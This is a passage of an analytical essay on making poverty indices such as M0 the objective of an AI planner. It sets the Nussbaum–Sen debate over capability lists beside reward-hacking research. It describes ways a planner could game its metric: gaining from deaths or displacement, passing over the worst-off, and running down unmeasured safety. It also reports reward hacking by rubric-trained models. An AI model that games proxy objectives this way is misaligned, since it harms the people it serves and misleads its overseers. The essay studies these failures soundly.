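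The district can illustrate the proof. If households 1 and 3 swap their nutrition status, household 1 becomes well nourished and household 3 becomes deprived. Each then has three deprivations, where before they had four and two. In a district where household 3 was just as badly off as household 1 in schooling, water and housing, the same swap would only make the two households trade places, so a symmetric measure couldn't change. But under Dimensional Breakdown, the effect of a change in nutrition can't depend on schooling, water or housing. The measure therefore can't change in the original district either, but Dimensional Transfer requires it to fall.

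This swap leaves M0 at 0.45 but lowers the squared count from 0.3625 to 0.3375. The drawback of that sensitivity is that the effect of providing clean water on the index now depends on what else the household lacks.

The planner doesn't need a breakdown by dimension, because it can calculate the squared count directly for any plan, but the lack of one is a problem for the people who have to check its work. If a water department wants to know how much of the district's poverty it is responsible for, the answer now depends on other deprivations as well as water.

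They can still get an approximate answer with the Shapley method, which *Distribution-Sensitive Multidimensional Poverty Measures* proposes. The method removes the dimensions in every order and credits each one with its average effect on the total. Alkire and Foster (2019), in *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement*, tested this on an example built like the global MPI and found that it could produce counterintuitive results. Among the inequality-sensitive measures in their family, only the squared count avoided this problem. It also has a simple formula, in which each dimension's contribution is its weight, times the share of people who are poor and deprived in it, times the average deprivation score of those people.

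In the district, water contributes 0.1125, nutrition and schooling 0.0875 each, and housing 0.075. Under M0, nutrition, schooling and housing contributed equally. Housing now contributes less because one of the two poor households that lack it is household 3, which has few other deprivations. But reducing one deprivation can also change another's contribution. If household 1 gets enough to eat, water's contribution falls from 0.1125 to 0.10, although nobody's water has changed.

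For measurement, Alkire and Foster recommend keeping M0 as the main figure and reporting the squared count beside it. The two usually give similar rankings. Among the 12 regions of Cameroon they studied with 2011 survey data, only two pairs changed places when they switched measures. In one pair, Est has a slightly higher M0 than Adamaoua (0.274 against 0.269), but Adamaoua has the higher squared count (0.154 against 0.147) because more of its poor people have many deprivations. This similarity is much less reassuring for a planner, because two measures can rank regions almost identically and still lead to completely different choices about which household in a village to help first.

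### Deaths, departures and arrivals

If household 1 dies, M0 falls from 0.45 to 0.3125, because the index averages over the current population and only four households remain, with censored scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0. This is a larger fall than the planner could get by removing any single deprivation. Squaring the scores makes the problem worse, because household 1 then accounts for more of the total. Its death lowers the squared count by 44%, compared with 31% for M0.

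This matters even if the planner never plans anyone's death, because it compares predictions. If household 1 would survive with a clinic at one site but die with the clinic at another, and the sites are otherwise equal, the second site has the better predicted score.

Leaving the district has the same effect on M0 as dying. M0 falls when a household with an above-average censored score leaves or one with a below-average score arrives. If one more household with no deprivations moved in, M0 would fall to 0.375, so the planner would lower the index more by attracting such a household than by ending one of household 1's deprivations. M0 could also fall if poor people dropped out of the data. Sahoo and colleagues note that household surveys are thought to under-represent refugees, internally displaced people and stateless people, particularly those in camps. A plan that displaced poor families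 into a camp could therefore improve the figures simply because the surveys missed them.

The global MPI's child mortality indicator is a partial safeguard because it gives a planner some reason to prevent children's deaths. But once a child has died, the planner can remove that deprivation only by waiting for the indicator's five-year window to pass. The indicator also doesn't cover adults, and if a whole household dies, there is nobody left to survey.

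The economists Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee addressed this problem for income poverty in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (2007). They considered it a paradox that standard measures fall when a poor person dies of poverty. They proposed measures that keep counting people who die early for the years they could normally have expected to live.

A planner's objective could similarly use a fixed cohort. The ministry would list the households at the start and always divide by five, whatever happened to them. Those that moved away would keep their last score until someone traced them. This would remove the gain from driving people out or attracting prosperous newcomers.

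If a household keeps its last score when it dies, M0 doesn't change, so the planner has no reason to prevent the death. If death counts as total deprivation, with a score of 1, household 5's death raises M0 by 0.20, but household 1's doesn't raise it at all, because household 1 already scored 1. The planner would then prioritise keeping the best-off households alive. A higher score for death, such as 2, would give it a reason to keep household 1 alive, but only half as strong as its reason to keep household 5 alive.

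The ministry could avoid this by adding the same fixed penalty for every premature death, on top of the household's last score. It could instead keep mortality out of the index and limit the set A of permitted plans to those that don't raise anyone's predicted risk of death. Either way, it has to decide separately how to treat children born after the list was made, who would otherwise not count.

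### Changes that cross no cutoff

M0 doesn't change when someone improves without reaching a deprivation cutoff, which gives the planner another reason to pass over the worst-off. It first helps people who are just below the deprivation cutoff in some dimension and whose households have deprivation scores just above the poverty cutoff. Someone with no schooling, in a household with every other deprivation, is the lowest priority because they are furthest from both cutoffs.

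Losses can also go unrecorded, because M0 doesn't depend on how far a household is above a deprivation cutoff or on how the non-poor are doing. The planner can therefore take things from some people without raising the index.

Household 5 has no deprivations, so it could lose its clean water and still score only 0.25, which the method censors. If the planner diverted that water to household 3, M0 would fall by 0.10, even though the district would have the same number of deprivations. The planner could also cut household 5's schooling from twelve years to six without affecting any score. Some redistribution of this kind may be justified, but M0 can't be used to judge when, because it gives no weight to household 5's losses.

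Measures of depth such as M1 and M2 would record some of these changes, because they respond to gains below a deprivation cutoff. They need cardinal data, however. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) proposes an alternative for when the data are only ordinal, based on how far a person's relative position is from the top of the distribution. This measure ranked countries much as the standard poverty gap did.

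If the planner calculates this measure from the current distribution, a family with a dirt floor could appear less deprived because other people's floors had got worse. The paper notes that comparisons over time require a deliberate choice of reference distribution. The safest choice for a planner would be the distribution from before it started work, because it can't alter that one.

None of these measures records losses above the deprivation cutoffs. The ministry could limit those directly, for example by ruling out any plan that leaves a household worse off in a listed dimension without its consent. Bourguignon and Fields set a similar limit in their problem by requiring every transfer to be zero or more. They observed that without it, the policymaker could reduce the headcount ratio even further by taking money from the poorest of the poor and giving it to the richest of the poor.

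### A goal that can be finished

One clear advantage of M0 over a sum of everyone's welfare is that it can't go below zero. A planner maximising the sum of incomes could always raise the total with more money, land or authority, and might get the largest gains from people who were already rich. A planner minimising M0 has nothing left to gain once nobody is poor. In the district, the planner reaches zero by removing six deprivations: three from household 1, two from household 2 and one from household 3.

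Each of the first four households still has one deprivation at that point. The planner has no reason to end these deprivations, even if it already has the money to do so. It also has no reason to avoid making household 5 worse off, as long as that household has no more than one deprivation. Once M0 reaches zero, the planner is indifferent among all the plans that keep it there, though some are much better for people than others.

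The loss from ignoring everyone above a poverty line may be small when poverty is widespread. Sahoo and colleagues compared their gap-minimising policies with policies trained to maximise the average logarithm of consumption, a common proxy for welfare that has no upper limit. The gap-minimising policies achieved 99% of the improvement that the other policies did. The two objectives lead to similar spending as long as most of the spending that helps goes to very poor people, but they would diverge as the district got richer.

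A goal that can be completed can still lead to extreme spending if the target is exactly zero. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each of their 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year, or 19% of the cost of paying everyone a basic income at the poverty line. Reaching the last poor household would take nearly the full basic income, because nobody knows which household it is. A planner told to reach zero would therefore have a reason to demand the other 81%, or to collect far more information about everyone. Setting the target at 1% would remove most of that pressure, but the ministry would have to accept that some people remain poor and make sure that the same people weren't left out every year.

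Penalising the planner for overshooting is another way to make it stop. Yamin's main objective does this by counting income above the poverty line as a loss, partly because evidence from Indonesia links payments to ineligible households with higher crime and less participation in community groups. In simulations for Ethiopia and Mali, this rule left part of the budget unspent while there were still poor people it could have helped. A rule that counted only the remaining shortfalls kept spending and closed more of them.

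The ministry can get more of the benefit by deciding in advance what the planner does once it meets the target. It could have the planner return unspent money and stop, or move on to the deprivations of households like household 4, with limits on A to protect the earlier gains. A planner that stops has no use for resources beyond those needed to keep poverty at the target level. One that moves on does more good, but it again has a use for more money until it has ended all ten deprivations in the district.

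## Choosing which dimensions count

A better formula can't help a household whose main problem isn't among the dimensions it counts. If people in the district are afraid to walk home at night, a planner whose objective covers only nutrition, schooling, water and housing has no reason to address this, however carefully the ministry has set the cutoffs. Counting only money doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing a limited set of resources also imposes assumptions about well-being, as Alkire (2015) points out in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*.

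Someone has to decide which dimensions go on the list. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the capability approach, thinks a good argument can justify a single list for all countries, while Sen thinks no theorist should fix a list before public discussion.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, asks what people must be able to do and be to live a life worthy of human dignity, and arrives at ten capabilities. The last column of the table gives the closest indicators in the global MPI.

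| Capability | What it covers | Closest MPI indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to the end of a life of normal length | Child mortality |
| Bodily health | Good health, nourishment and shelter | Nutrition, sanitation, drinking water, cooking fuel, housing |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault (including sexual and domestic violence), choice in reproduction | None |
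| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, religious and artistic life | Years of schooling, school attendance |
| Emotions | Loving, grieving and forming attachments without being blighted by fear | None |
| Practical reason | Forming a conception of the good and planning one's own life | None |
| Affiliation | Living with others, with self-respect and without discrimination | None |
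| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | None |
| Play | Laughing and enjoying recreation | None |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, and property and work on equal terms | Assets |

Electricity, the remaining MPI indicator, helps with several of these. Six of the ten capabilities have no indicator at all.

Nussbaum holds that a just society guarantees every citizen at least a threshold level of all ten central capabilities. If it neglects one to promote the others, it has "shortchanged its citizens". In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she adds that the ten are not commensurable, and that many accounts of poverty wrongly suggest that people are all right if they have enough of one thing, such as income.

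Nussbaum defends this by comparing the right to vote with the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Some riders would pay a lot to keep that freedom, while many citizens would pay very little to keep the vote. She still thinks losing the vote is worse, because justice entitles everyone to it and no citizen should have to bear its loss. A planner that ranked freedoms by what people would pay for them would put these two in the wrong order.

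If Nussbaum is right, W can't be a weighted sum, because in a weighted sum enough extra housing makes up for any loss of safety. Her view fits better as a constraint that excludes from A, the set of permitted plans, any plan that leaves someone below a threshold. But in a poor district, the ministry may not be able to afford any plan that meets this constraint. Nussbaum accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities, but gives no rule for setting them.

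Mark Stein, a utilitarian critic, argues that her theory requires enormous spending on people who would benefit very little, and that it offers no principled way to choose between two people below a threshold, even when one option would do far more good. A theory of constitutional rights can perhaps leave such conflicts to politicians, but a planner with a small budget in a poor district faces them in nearly every decision.

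The list can also seem paternalistic, since people in the district might reasonably ask why they should accept a philosopher's account of what they need. Nussbaum replies that her list is open to revision and general enough for countries to apply it differently. A law on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. People with different religions can accept the list for political purposes without agreeing on the meaning of life. The list also includes the freedoms of speech, association and conscience that dissenters need.

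Nussbaum also makes capabilities the goal and leaves people to decide whether to use them. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics and would object to compulsory voting, but they support the right to vote. Finally, she separates justifying her list of capabilities from imposing it. She offers the list as a basis for persuasion and would allow economic or military sanctions only in very grave cases.

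These are good replies for a list that people debate and write into constitutions, but the last two are weaker when the list is a planner's objective. Records usually show whether people voted but rarely whether they could have, so a planner might push up turnout, which the Amish would resent. The planner also starts acting on the list as soon as the ministry installs it, which closes the gap between justifying the list and imposing it. The ministry would have to recreate that gap, perhaps by requiring an elected council to approve each plan.

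### Sen's case against a fixed list

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) rejects the use of a single list, chosen by theorists without public discussion, for every purpose and every society. He compares a fixed and final list to a mausoleum. He does not object to lists in general, and he helped to design the Human Development Index, which covers income, length of life and education. He describes its list as a very minimal one that statisticians could calculate from available figures. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) notes that leaving a capability off a fixed list for all purposes gives it a weight of zero in every exercise, whatever the social conditions.

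Sen opposes a single fixed list of capabilities, partly because people need different lists for different tasks, such as measuring poverty or specifying human rights. Conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and to worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made that capability very important. Public debate can also reveal things that earlier lists missed. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which few people had clearly recognised before.

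Sen also rejects ranking the items so that the top one always comes first, because the smallest gain in nourishment would then outweigh a large loss of shelter. Nourishment may deserve priority while people are starving, and shelter once they are well fed. A planner that succeeds changes these conditions, so a list that is right for the district in the planner's first year could be wrong by its tenth, even if nobody's values have changed.

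Nussbaum finds Sen's position too vague to guide anyone. Freedoms conflict, as when a company's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are bad, such as a husband's legal freedom to have sex with his wife without her consent. She reports that Sen replied in a public discussion that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, and that he compared it to male strength. She answered that some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition. Nussbaum seems right, at least for a planner. If the ministry tells it to expand freedom, it still has to know whose freedom to do what, and so does any AI system told to widen people's options in general.

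She also worries that powerful people will control the discussion. Many traditions have treated women as second-class citizens and considered this just. If every society chooses its own list, she argues, women's basic entitlements are left "up for grabs".

Sen replies that public reasoning doesn't mean accepting the priorities of dominant groups, especially where people lack information and can't disagree openly. He wants discussion to include views from "a certain distance", a phrase he takes from Adam Smith, so that people examine their own customs as outsiders might. He adds that supposedly foreign criticisms often match those of dissidents inside the country. This test helps the ministry recognise a bad consultation. If women stay silent at a village meeting, for example, its result shouldn't count for much. But the test doesn't tell the ministry what to put on the list until it can hold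 a better consultation.

Sen's deliberative procedure may also require more fixed content than he admits. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that the procedure can't be neutral about what is valuable, because it already assumes that deliberation and the capabilities people need to take part in it are valuable. A ministry could build on this by fixing only the items that let people challenge the list, such as basic education, free speech and safety from attack, and protecting them with limits on A. Everything else, including play and concern for other species, would stay open to revision.

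### How researchers choose in practice

Researchers rarely wait for this dispute to end before choosing dimensions. In *Choosing Dimensions*, Alkire (2008) says they make these choices all the time without explaining why, so readers can't tell whether a list reflects people's values, a convention or convenience. She thinks even one short paragraph of explanation would be valuable.

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, also rejects a definitive list, and proposes five criteria for drawing up a list. Anyone drawing one up should state it openly and defend it, justify the method that produced it, and choose a level of detail that suits its purpose. If the list is meant to guide policy, they should first write an ideal list that ignores limits on data and feasibility, then reduce it to a practical one. The list should include everything important, without items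 that reduce to other items.

The two-stage rule is especially useful for a planner. The ministry cares about any item that is on the ideal list but not the practical one, but the planner doesn't count it. If the ministry keeps both lists, its staff know which items they have to monitor on their own.

Robeyns used her procedure to compare women and men in Western societies. The studies she surveyed showed women worse off on some dimensions and better off on a few. Someone who chose the dimensions carelessly or dishonestly could therefore have made the gap look larger or smaller.

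Alkire identifies five ways people arrive at a list. The ministry could hold repeated discussions in which residents say what matters to them. It could adopt a list that already has public support, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It could rely on a theory, either Nussbaum's or a researcher's own informed guess. It could study evidence about people's values, including how they behave as consumers. Or it could use whatever data it has. The *Technical introduction to the AF Method*, from OPHI, the Oxford initiative that Alkire directs, notes that people often combine these methods and that nearly everyone has to consider which data exist.

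Each of these ways of choosing dimensions is unreliable on its own. Residents may leave out the concerns of people who don't speak up, an international list may miss something that matters locally, and evidence about behaviour may only reflect adaptive preferences. Alkire therefore asks that the people affected be able to examine the list, challenge it and have it amended for as long as it is in use.

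She also separates dimensions that are part of well-being from those that only help produce it. In her example, a poor rural community believes that good cricket players become more productive workers, so researchers might include cricket skills in a poverty measure to test the idea. That would be harmless in a study, but if the ministry put cricket skills into W, the planner would have a reason to improve people's cricket even after it became clear that cricket didn't make them more productive. A planner can look for useful means by itself, so the ministry should try to list only ends.

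### How data chose the dimensions of the global MPI

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) was limited to health, education and living standards by the available data, rather than by a theory about what matters most. Duncan Green of Oxfam complained that the new index had only three dimensions, partly because it relied on existing data sets. In *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby* (Green, 2010), Alkire replied that data constraints were the *only* reason. She and her colleagues wanted to include other dimensions, and she named violence, informal work, disempowerment, and isolation or humiliation as missing.

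Alkire had made the case for collecting such data three years earlier in *The Missing Dimensions of Poverty Data* (2007), which looked at four major household surveys run by the World Bank, the US aid agency and UNICEF. The surveys contained hardly anything on the quality of people's work, their power to pursue their own goals, their safety from violence, or their ability to go about without shame, although some countries had added questions of their own. Since all the entries in a deprivation score must describe the same household, the index couldn't simply use violence figures from police records. Alkire proposed short sets of questions that the existing surveys could add, but in 2026 the index still had the same three dimensions.

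A list based on evidence of what people value would have been very different. Alkire cites *Voices of the Poor*, a study by Deepa Narayan and others, which found that poor people valued employment, safety, dignity, freedom of choice and action, and peace of mind. The missing dimensions cover nearly all of these.

Adding dimensions can change who counts as worst off. In Alkire's illustration, four people are poor in one, one, three and three of the usual dimensions (health, education and income), respectively. When she adds safety, employment and empowerment, the totals become four, two, three and six out of six. The first person, who had been tied with the second as least poor, is now poorer than the third. A planner that ranked people by need using only the usual dimensions would have given the first person too low a priority, and could not have detected the error from its data.

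### When the list instructs a planner

If a statistician leaves violence out of a poverty index, no one becomes less safe, and readers can see the omission and consult a crime survey. A planner that uses the index as its objective W will spend money on safety only when this improves something on the list, such as school attendance where girls stay home because the road is dangerous. It will also accept any loss of safety in return for a listed gain and, under conditions that theorists have identified, will keep doing so without limit. The damage will be hard to notice because violence was left off the list for lack of data.

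Even a complete list of capabilities would leave out whether people are treated fairly. Sen observes that women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care, so a planner that wanted to equalise the capability to live long could give women less medical attention than men for the same illnesses. Sen thinks this would plainly be unfair, and that capabilities can't explain why, because the unfairness lies in how the planner treats people rather than in what they end up able to do. The ministry would need a separate rule against it.

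London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, have built a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone, using capabilities. For each person i, the set Qᵢ contains every combination of functionings, b, that the person could achieve with their resources, abilities and social conditions. A function r rates each combination on every item of a list of basic capabilities, and θᵢ gives the minimum for each item. The person's real freedom is the set of combinations that meet all the minimums at once:

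Qᵢ* = {b in Qᵢ : r(b) ≥ θᵢ on every item}

An AI system must never empty this set for someone who has at least one such combination. London and Heidari add a condition to protect the life plans that people choose for themselves. They also avoid measuring a whole life on a single scale, so there may be no best option.

Requiring all the minimums at once is a strength. Suppose a woman in the district can earn enough to eat only by walking to a distant market along a road where she is likely to be attacked. She could be fed or safe, but no combination gives her both, so Qᵢ* is empty. A planner that put her in this position by closing a nearer market would violate the condition.

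But this works only if safety is on the list. Without it, Qᵢ* would still contain the combination in which she walks the road and eats, and closing the nearer market would pass. London and Heidari take the list as given, with Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example. They also assume that someone has set the minimums. In their model, these can vary with a person's characteristics, such as a profound disability, but not with the society the person lives in. Ratti and Graves, who build on the same ten capabilities, say it isn't clear what Nussbaum's threshold is. The model also needs r to rate any way of living on items such as affiliation and practical reason, which most surveys don't cover.

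The condition also doesn't cover people whose Qᵢ* is empty to begin with, who in a poor district may be most of the people the ministry wants the planner to help. London and Heidari say the minimal duty towards them is not to impede their access to basic capabilities any further. London and Heidari don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries. Their model is more useful for checking a planner's proposals than for setting its goals.

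Developers of narrower systems can shorten the list of dimensions. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) suggests picking the capabilities that match the goal of the field where people will use the system, and reporting its effects on each. This is sensible for software that helps doctors detect eye disease, but a planner that chooses between clinics, roads and schools doesn't work within a single field, since its choices can affect almost any part of people's lives.

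### One district, two lists

Suppose the ministry is considering two lists of dimensions for the five households. One has the original four, for which the ministry has good data and wide agreement. The other adds personal safety, which households 2, 4 and 5 lack. The planner has $12,000 and can fund each of these projects in full or not at all.

| Project | Cost | Households helped | Deprivations ended |
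|---|---|---|---|
| Well | $3,000 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| School places | $4,500 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Food programme | $4,000 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| House repairs | $5,000 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Street lighting and a night patrol | $3,600 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 |

If every deprivation counts equally, whoever has it, the poverty cutoff doesn't affect the result. With the four-item list, the planner funds the well, the school places and the food programme, which end eight deprivations for $11,500. With the five-item list, it funds the well, the school places, and the lighting and patrol, which end nine deprivations for $11,100. It then doesn't have enough money left for the food programme, so households 1 and 2 stay undernourished.

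On the four-item list, the food plan does better, leaving 10% of possible deprivations in place compared with 20% under the safety plan. On the five-item list, the safety plan does better, leaving 16% compared with 20% under the food plan. These figures don't establish which list is right, and a longer list doesn't necessarily do more for the worst-off. Here it leads the planner to stop funding food for the two most deprived households and fund a patrol that helps household 5, which had no deprivations on the shorter list. The ministry might respond by giving nutrition more weight. If nutrition counted for more than one and a half times as much as each of the other items, the planner would fund the food programme again, but would have to give up either the patrol or the school places.

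Leaving safety out can also do direct harm. Suppose there is only enough money for a well. A well in the village centre would serve households 1 and 2, while one beside a road where people have been attacked would also serve household 3. A planner using the four-item list chooses the road because it serves more households. If fetching water there would make households 1 and 3 unsafe, a planner who adds safety as a fifth item counts three gains and two losses for the road, a net gain of one, and chooses the centre, which has two gains and no losses.

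The ministry can approve $7,500 of spending before it settles the whole dispute, because with the full budget both plans include the well and the school places. The lists differ only on how to spend the other $4,500, and residents can say whether they would rather have the food programme or the patrol. The ministry should interview each adult in private, because some of the people who are most afraid may live with the person they fear and are unlikely to say so at a public meeting.

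## What happens to the dimensions left out

Whichever programme the residents choose, the planner's objective will still leave out things they value. The planner may sacrifice these things for gains in the dimensions it counts. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is bound to happen and how bad it can get.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The cement floors were an example, since they stopped indicating savings and steady jobs once the planner started pouring them. Leaving a dimension out causes a different problem, because the figures for health and schooling can stay accurate while the omitted dimension gets worse.

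### A model of an incomplete objective

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value L attributes of the world. In the district these might be health, schooling, safety and friendship, so L would be 4. True utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A state s lists the level of every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

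The ministry gives the planner a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. The planner can take any path through the feasible states, as long as its proxy score approaches the highest possible value.

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the district settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the district settled with safety above its floor. The planner could lower safety slightly and use the freed resources to raise health slightly. Because the proxy includes health but not safety, its score would rise, so the district can't have settled at the planner's best state.

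Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content, but their numbers also work for the district. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. The best feasible state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20. Suppose the district starts with all four at 4, which uses 64 of the 100 units of resources, and the ministry tells the planner to maximise health plus schooling.

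| Stage | Health and schooling, each | Safety and friendship, each | Planner's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.83 | 4 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| Safety and friendship run down | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

If the planner uses the spare resources first, it initially does a lot of good. By the third row it has undone all of that good, although its score has kept rising. In the last step, residents lose two points of safety and friendship and gain 0.14 points of health and schooling. This leaves them much worse off but still raises the planner's score.

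In this example, the loss stops at 0 because the values are squared, so pushing safety below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. Suppose instead that each point below 0 freed one unit of resources. With floors of −10 for safety and friendship, the planner would raise health and schooling to 7.75 each, and true utility would end at about −4.5. With floors of −50, true utility would end at −80.

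### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition for losses of any size. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u must be compact, which for these functions just means bounded. A district that moves far enough in any direction must then reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

If the condition holds, for any utility level u, however low, and any unmentioned attribute, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation lowers utility to u or below. This is true of every incomplete proxy, so the ministry can't avoid it by choosing a better pair of attributes. If the condition fails, there is at least one proxy and one path along which utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

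It fails, for example, when the limit is on the plain sum of the attributes. If they could total at most 20, raising health by one point would always require lowering something else by one point. The planner could push health to 1,010 and safety to −1,000, leave the other two at 5 each, and utility would still be 20.

The damage therefore comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure these by an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so it falls from 0.125 at level 4 to about 0.07 at level 7. Health and schooling probably have diminishing returns, since a village's tenth clinic usually does less good than its first.

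### Whether a poor district fits the model

The start of the example most resembles a poor district, where the system has slack and improvements can help each other, as when clean water keeps children well enough to attend school. A planner may be able to raise the mentioned attributes for years without reducing the others. But a planner that keeps searching for a higher score will eventually use up the slack and face trade-offs, and the model allows it to start cutting safety even before then.

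The assumption that C rises with every attribute is more doubtful. It implies that less safety never makes schooling harder to provide, which is false where girls stay home because the road is dangerous. Suppose schooling can't exceed twice the level of safety. The planner in the example then ends with health at 7.45, schooling at 5.96, safety at 2.98 and friendship at 0, for a true utility of 16.4 instead of 14.14. It keeps only as much safety as schooling requires, so it protects girls on the road to school but not an old man who is afraid of his neighbours.

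Real floors also limit the loss. The share of residents who are safe can't fall below zero, and laws, customs and other officials may keep it well above that. If safety and friendship couldn't fall below 3, the planner would end at 18.8, which is better than where it started. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 are therefore unlikely to occur literally. However, the lowest possible level can still be very bad, as when one person's loss of safety ends in death.

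Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy always rewards further gains. M0 stops rewarding them once it reaches zero, but in a district where poverty is far from zero, a planner minimising M0 has the same reason to sacrifice safety as any other planner.

### What economists knew about paying people

Economists found a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when only part of the job is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may drill whatever is on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

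In one version of the model, the worker can move attention freely between two tasks, only one of which is measured, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied contracts that pay a wage plus a bonus proportional to measured results, and proved that the best such contract in this case has no bonus. Any bonus would draw all the worker's attention to the measured task. With a fixed wage, the worker is willing to do some work and to divide it as the employer asks.

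A ministry can't simply copy this solution. The planner in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model chooses plans only by its objective, so without an objective it has no basis for choosing a good plan over a bad one.

The result also changes if the tasks help each other. When the employer doesn't have to compensate the worker for risk, and the worker does some of the unmeasured task anyway, the best bonus rate on the measured task is

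B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. When B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best rate is 0.5 if the tasks compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, which is more than the extra effort on the measured task is worth by itself.

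A strong push on schooling could be right in a district where schooling and safety rise together, and harmful in one where they compete for money. The ministry has to look at safety to find out which kind of district it is dealing with.

### The claim that distortion is inevitable

In March 2026, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI systems and drew stronger conclusions. They start from five axioms:

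- The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, where N is at least 2.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- It has finite resources.
- The number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools it can combine.

This agent gives some weight to what its principal really wants, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's planner. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent follows the evaluation instead. If a dimension's true weight is w and its weight in the evaluation is r, the agent acts on an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. For a dimension the evaluation doesn't cover, r is 0, so the effective weight is (1 − λ)w. The distortion index, D, is the effective weight divided by w.

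Suppose λ is 0.8 and the ministry gives health, schooling and safety a weight of w = 1 each. The evaluation gives health a weight of 1.5 and schooling 1, and doesn't cover safety. D is then 1.4 for health, 1 for schooling and 0.2 for safety. If results grow with the square root of effort, the planner puts 65% of its effort into health, 33% into schooling and 1% into safety, while the ministry would want a third in each.

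Wang and Huang prove that an uncovered dimension gets too little effort whenever both the ideal plan and the agent's plan put some effort into every dimension. The proof is sound, but an inevitable shortfall can still be small. With λ at 0.1, safety would get 28% of the effort, close to its ideal share of one third.

They also claim that a covered dimension with an index D above 1 gets too much effort. This doesn't hold in general, because effort depends on all the weights at once. Let λ be 0.5 and the evaluation weights be 1.2 for health and 9 for schooling. D for health is then 1.1, but health gets less than 5% of the effort because schooling has a much larger weight. Ranking dimensions by D predicts which get the most effort only if their true weights are equal.

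One claim is that evaluation coverage shrinks towards zero as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator who can measure five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that dimensions multiply in this way and that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue for both assumptions but report no experiments. They also claim that the distortion gets worse without bound, but they do not show this. D for an uncovered dimension remains 1 − λ however many such dimensions there are.

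Counting dimensions by pairs of tools also fits a software agent better than a ministry's planner. A girl's safety on the road is one dimension whether the planner controls ten policies or a hundred. More policies give the planner more ways to affect her safety, but the same survey question can measure the result.

Wang and Huang anticipate a similar objection, that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback. This seems wrong even in their own model, where the principal's true objective is also a single number and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the principal wants. The result depends on whether the score takes safety into account, not on how many scores there are.

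### Evidence from trained models

Developers now train many language models with a reward that closely resembles a deprivation index. They write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Another model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to qualities that a rubric largely leaves out. They trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those from before training. The stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

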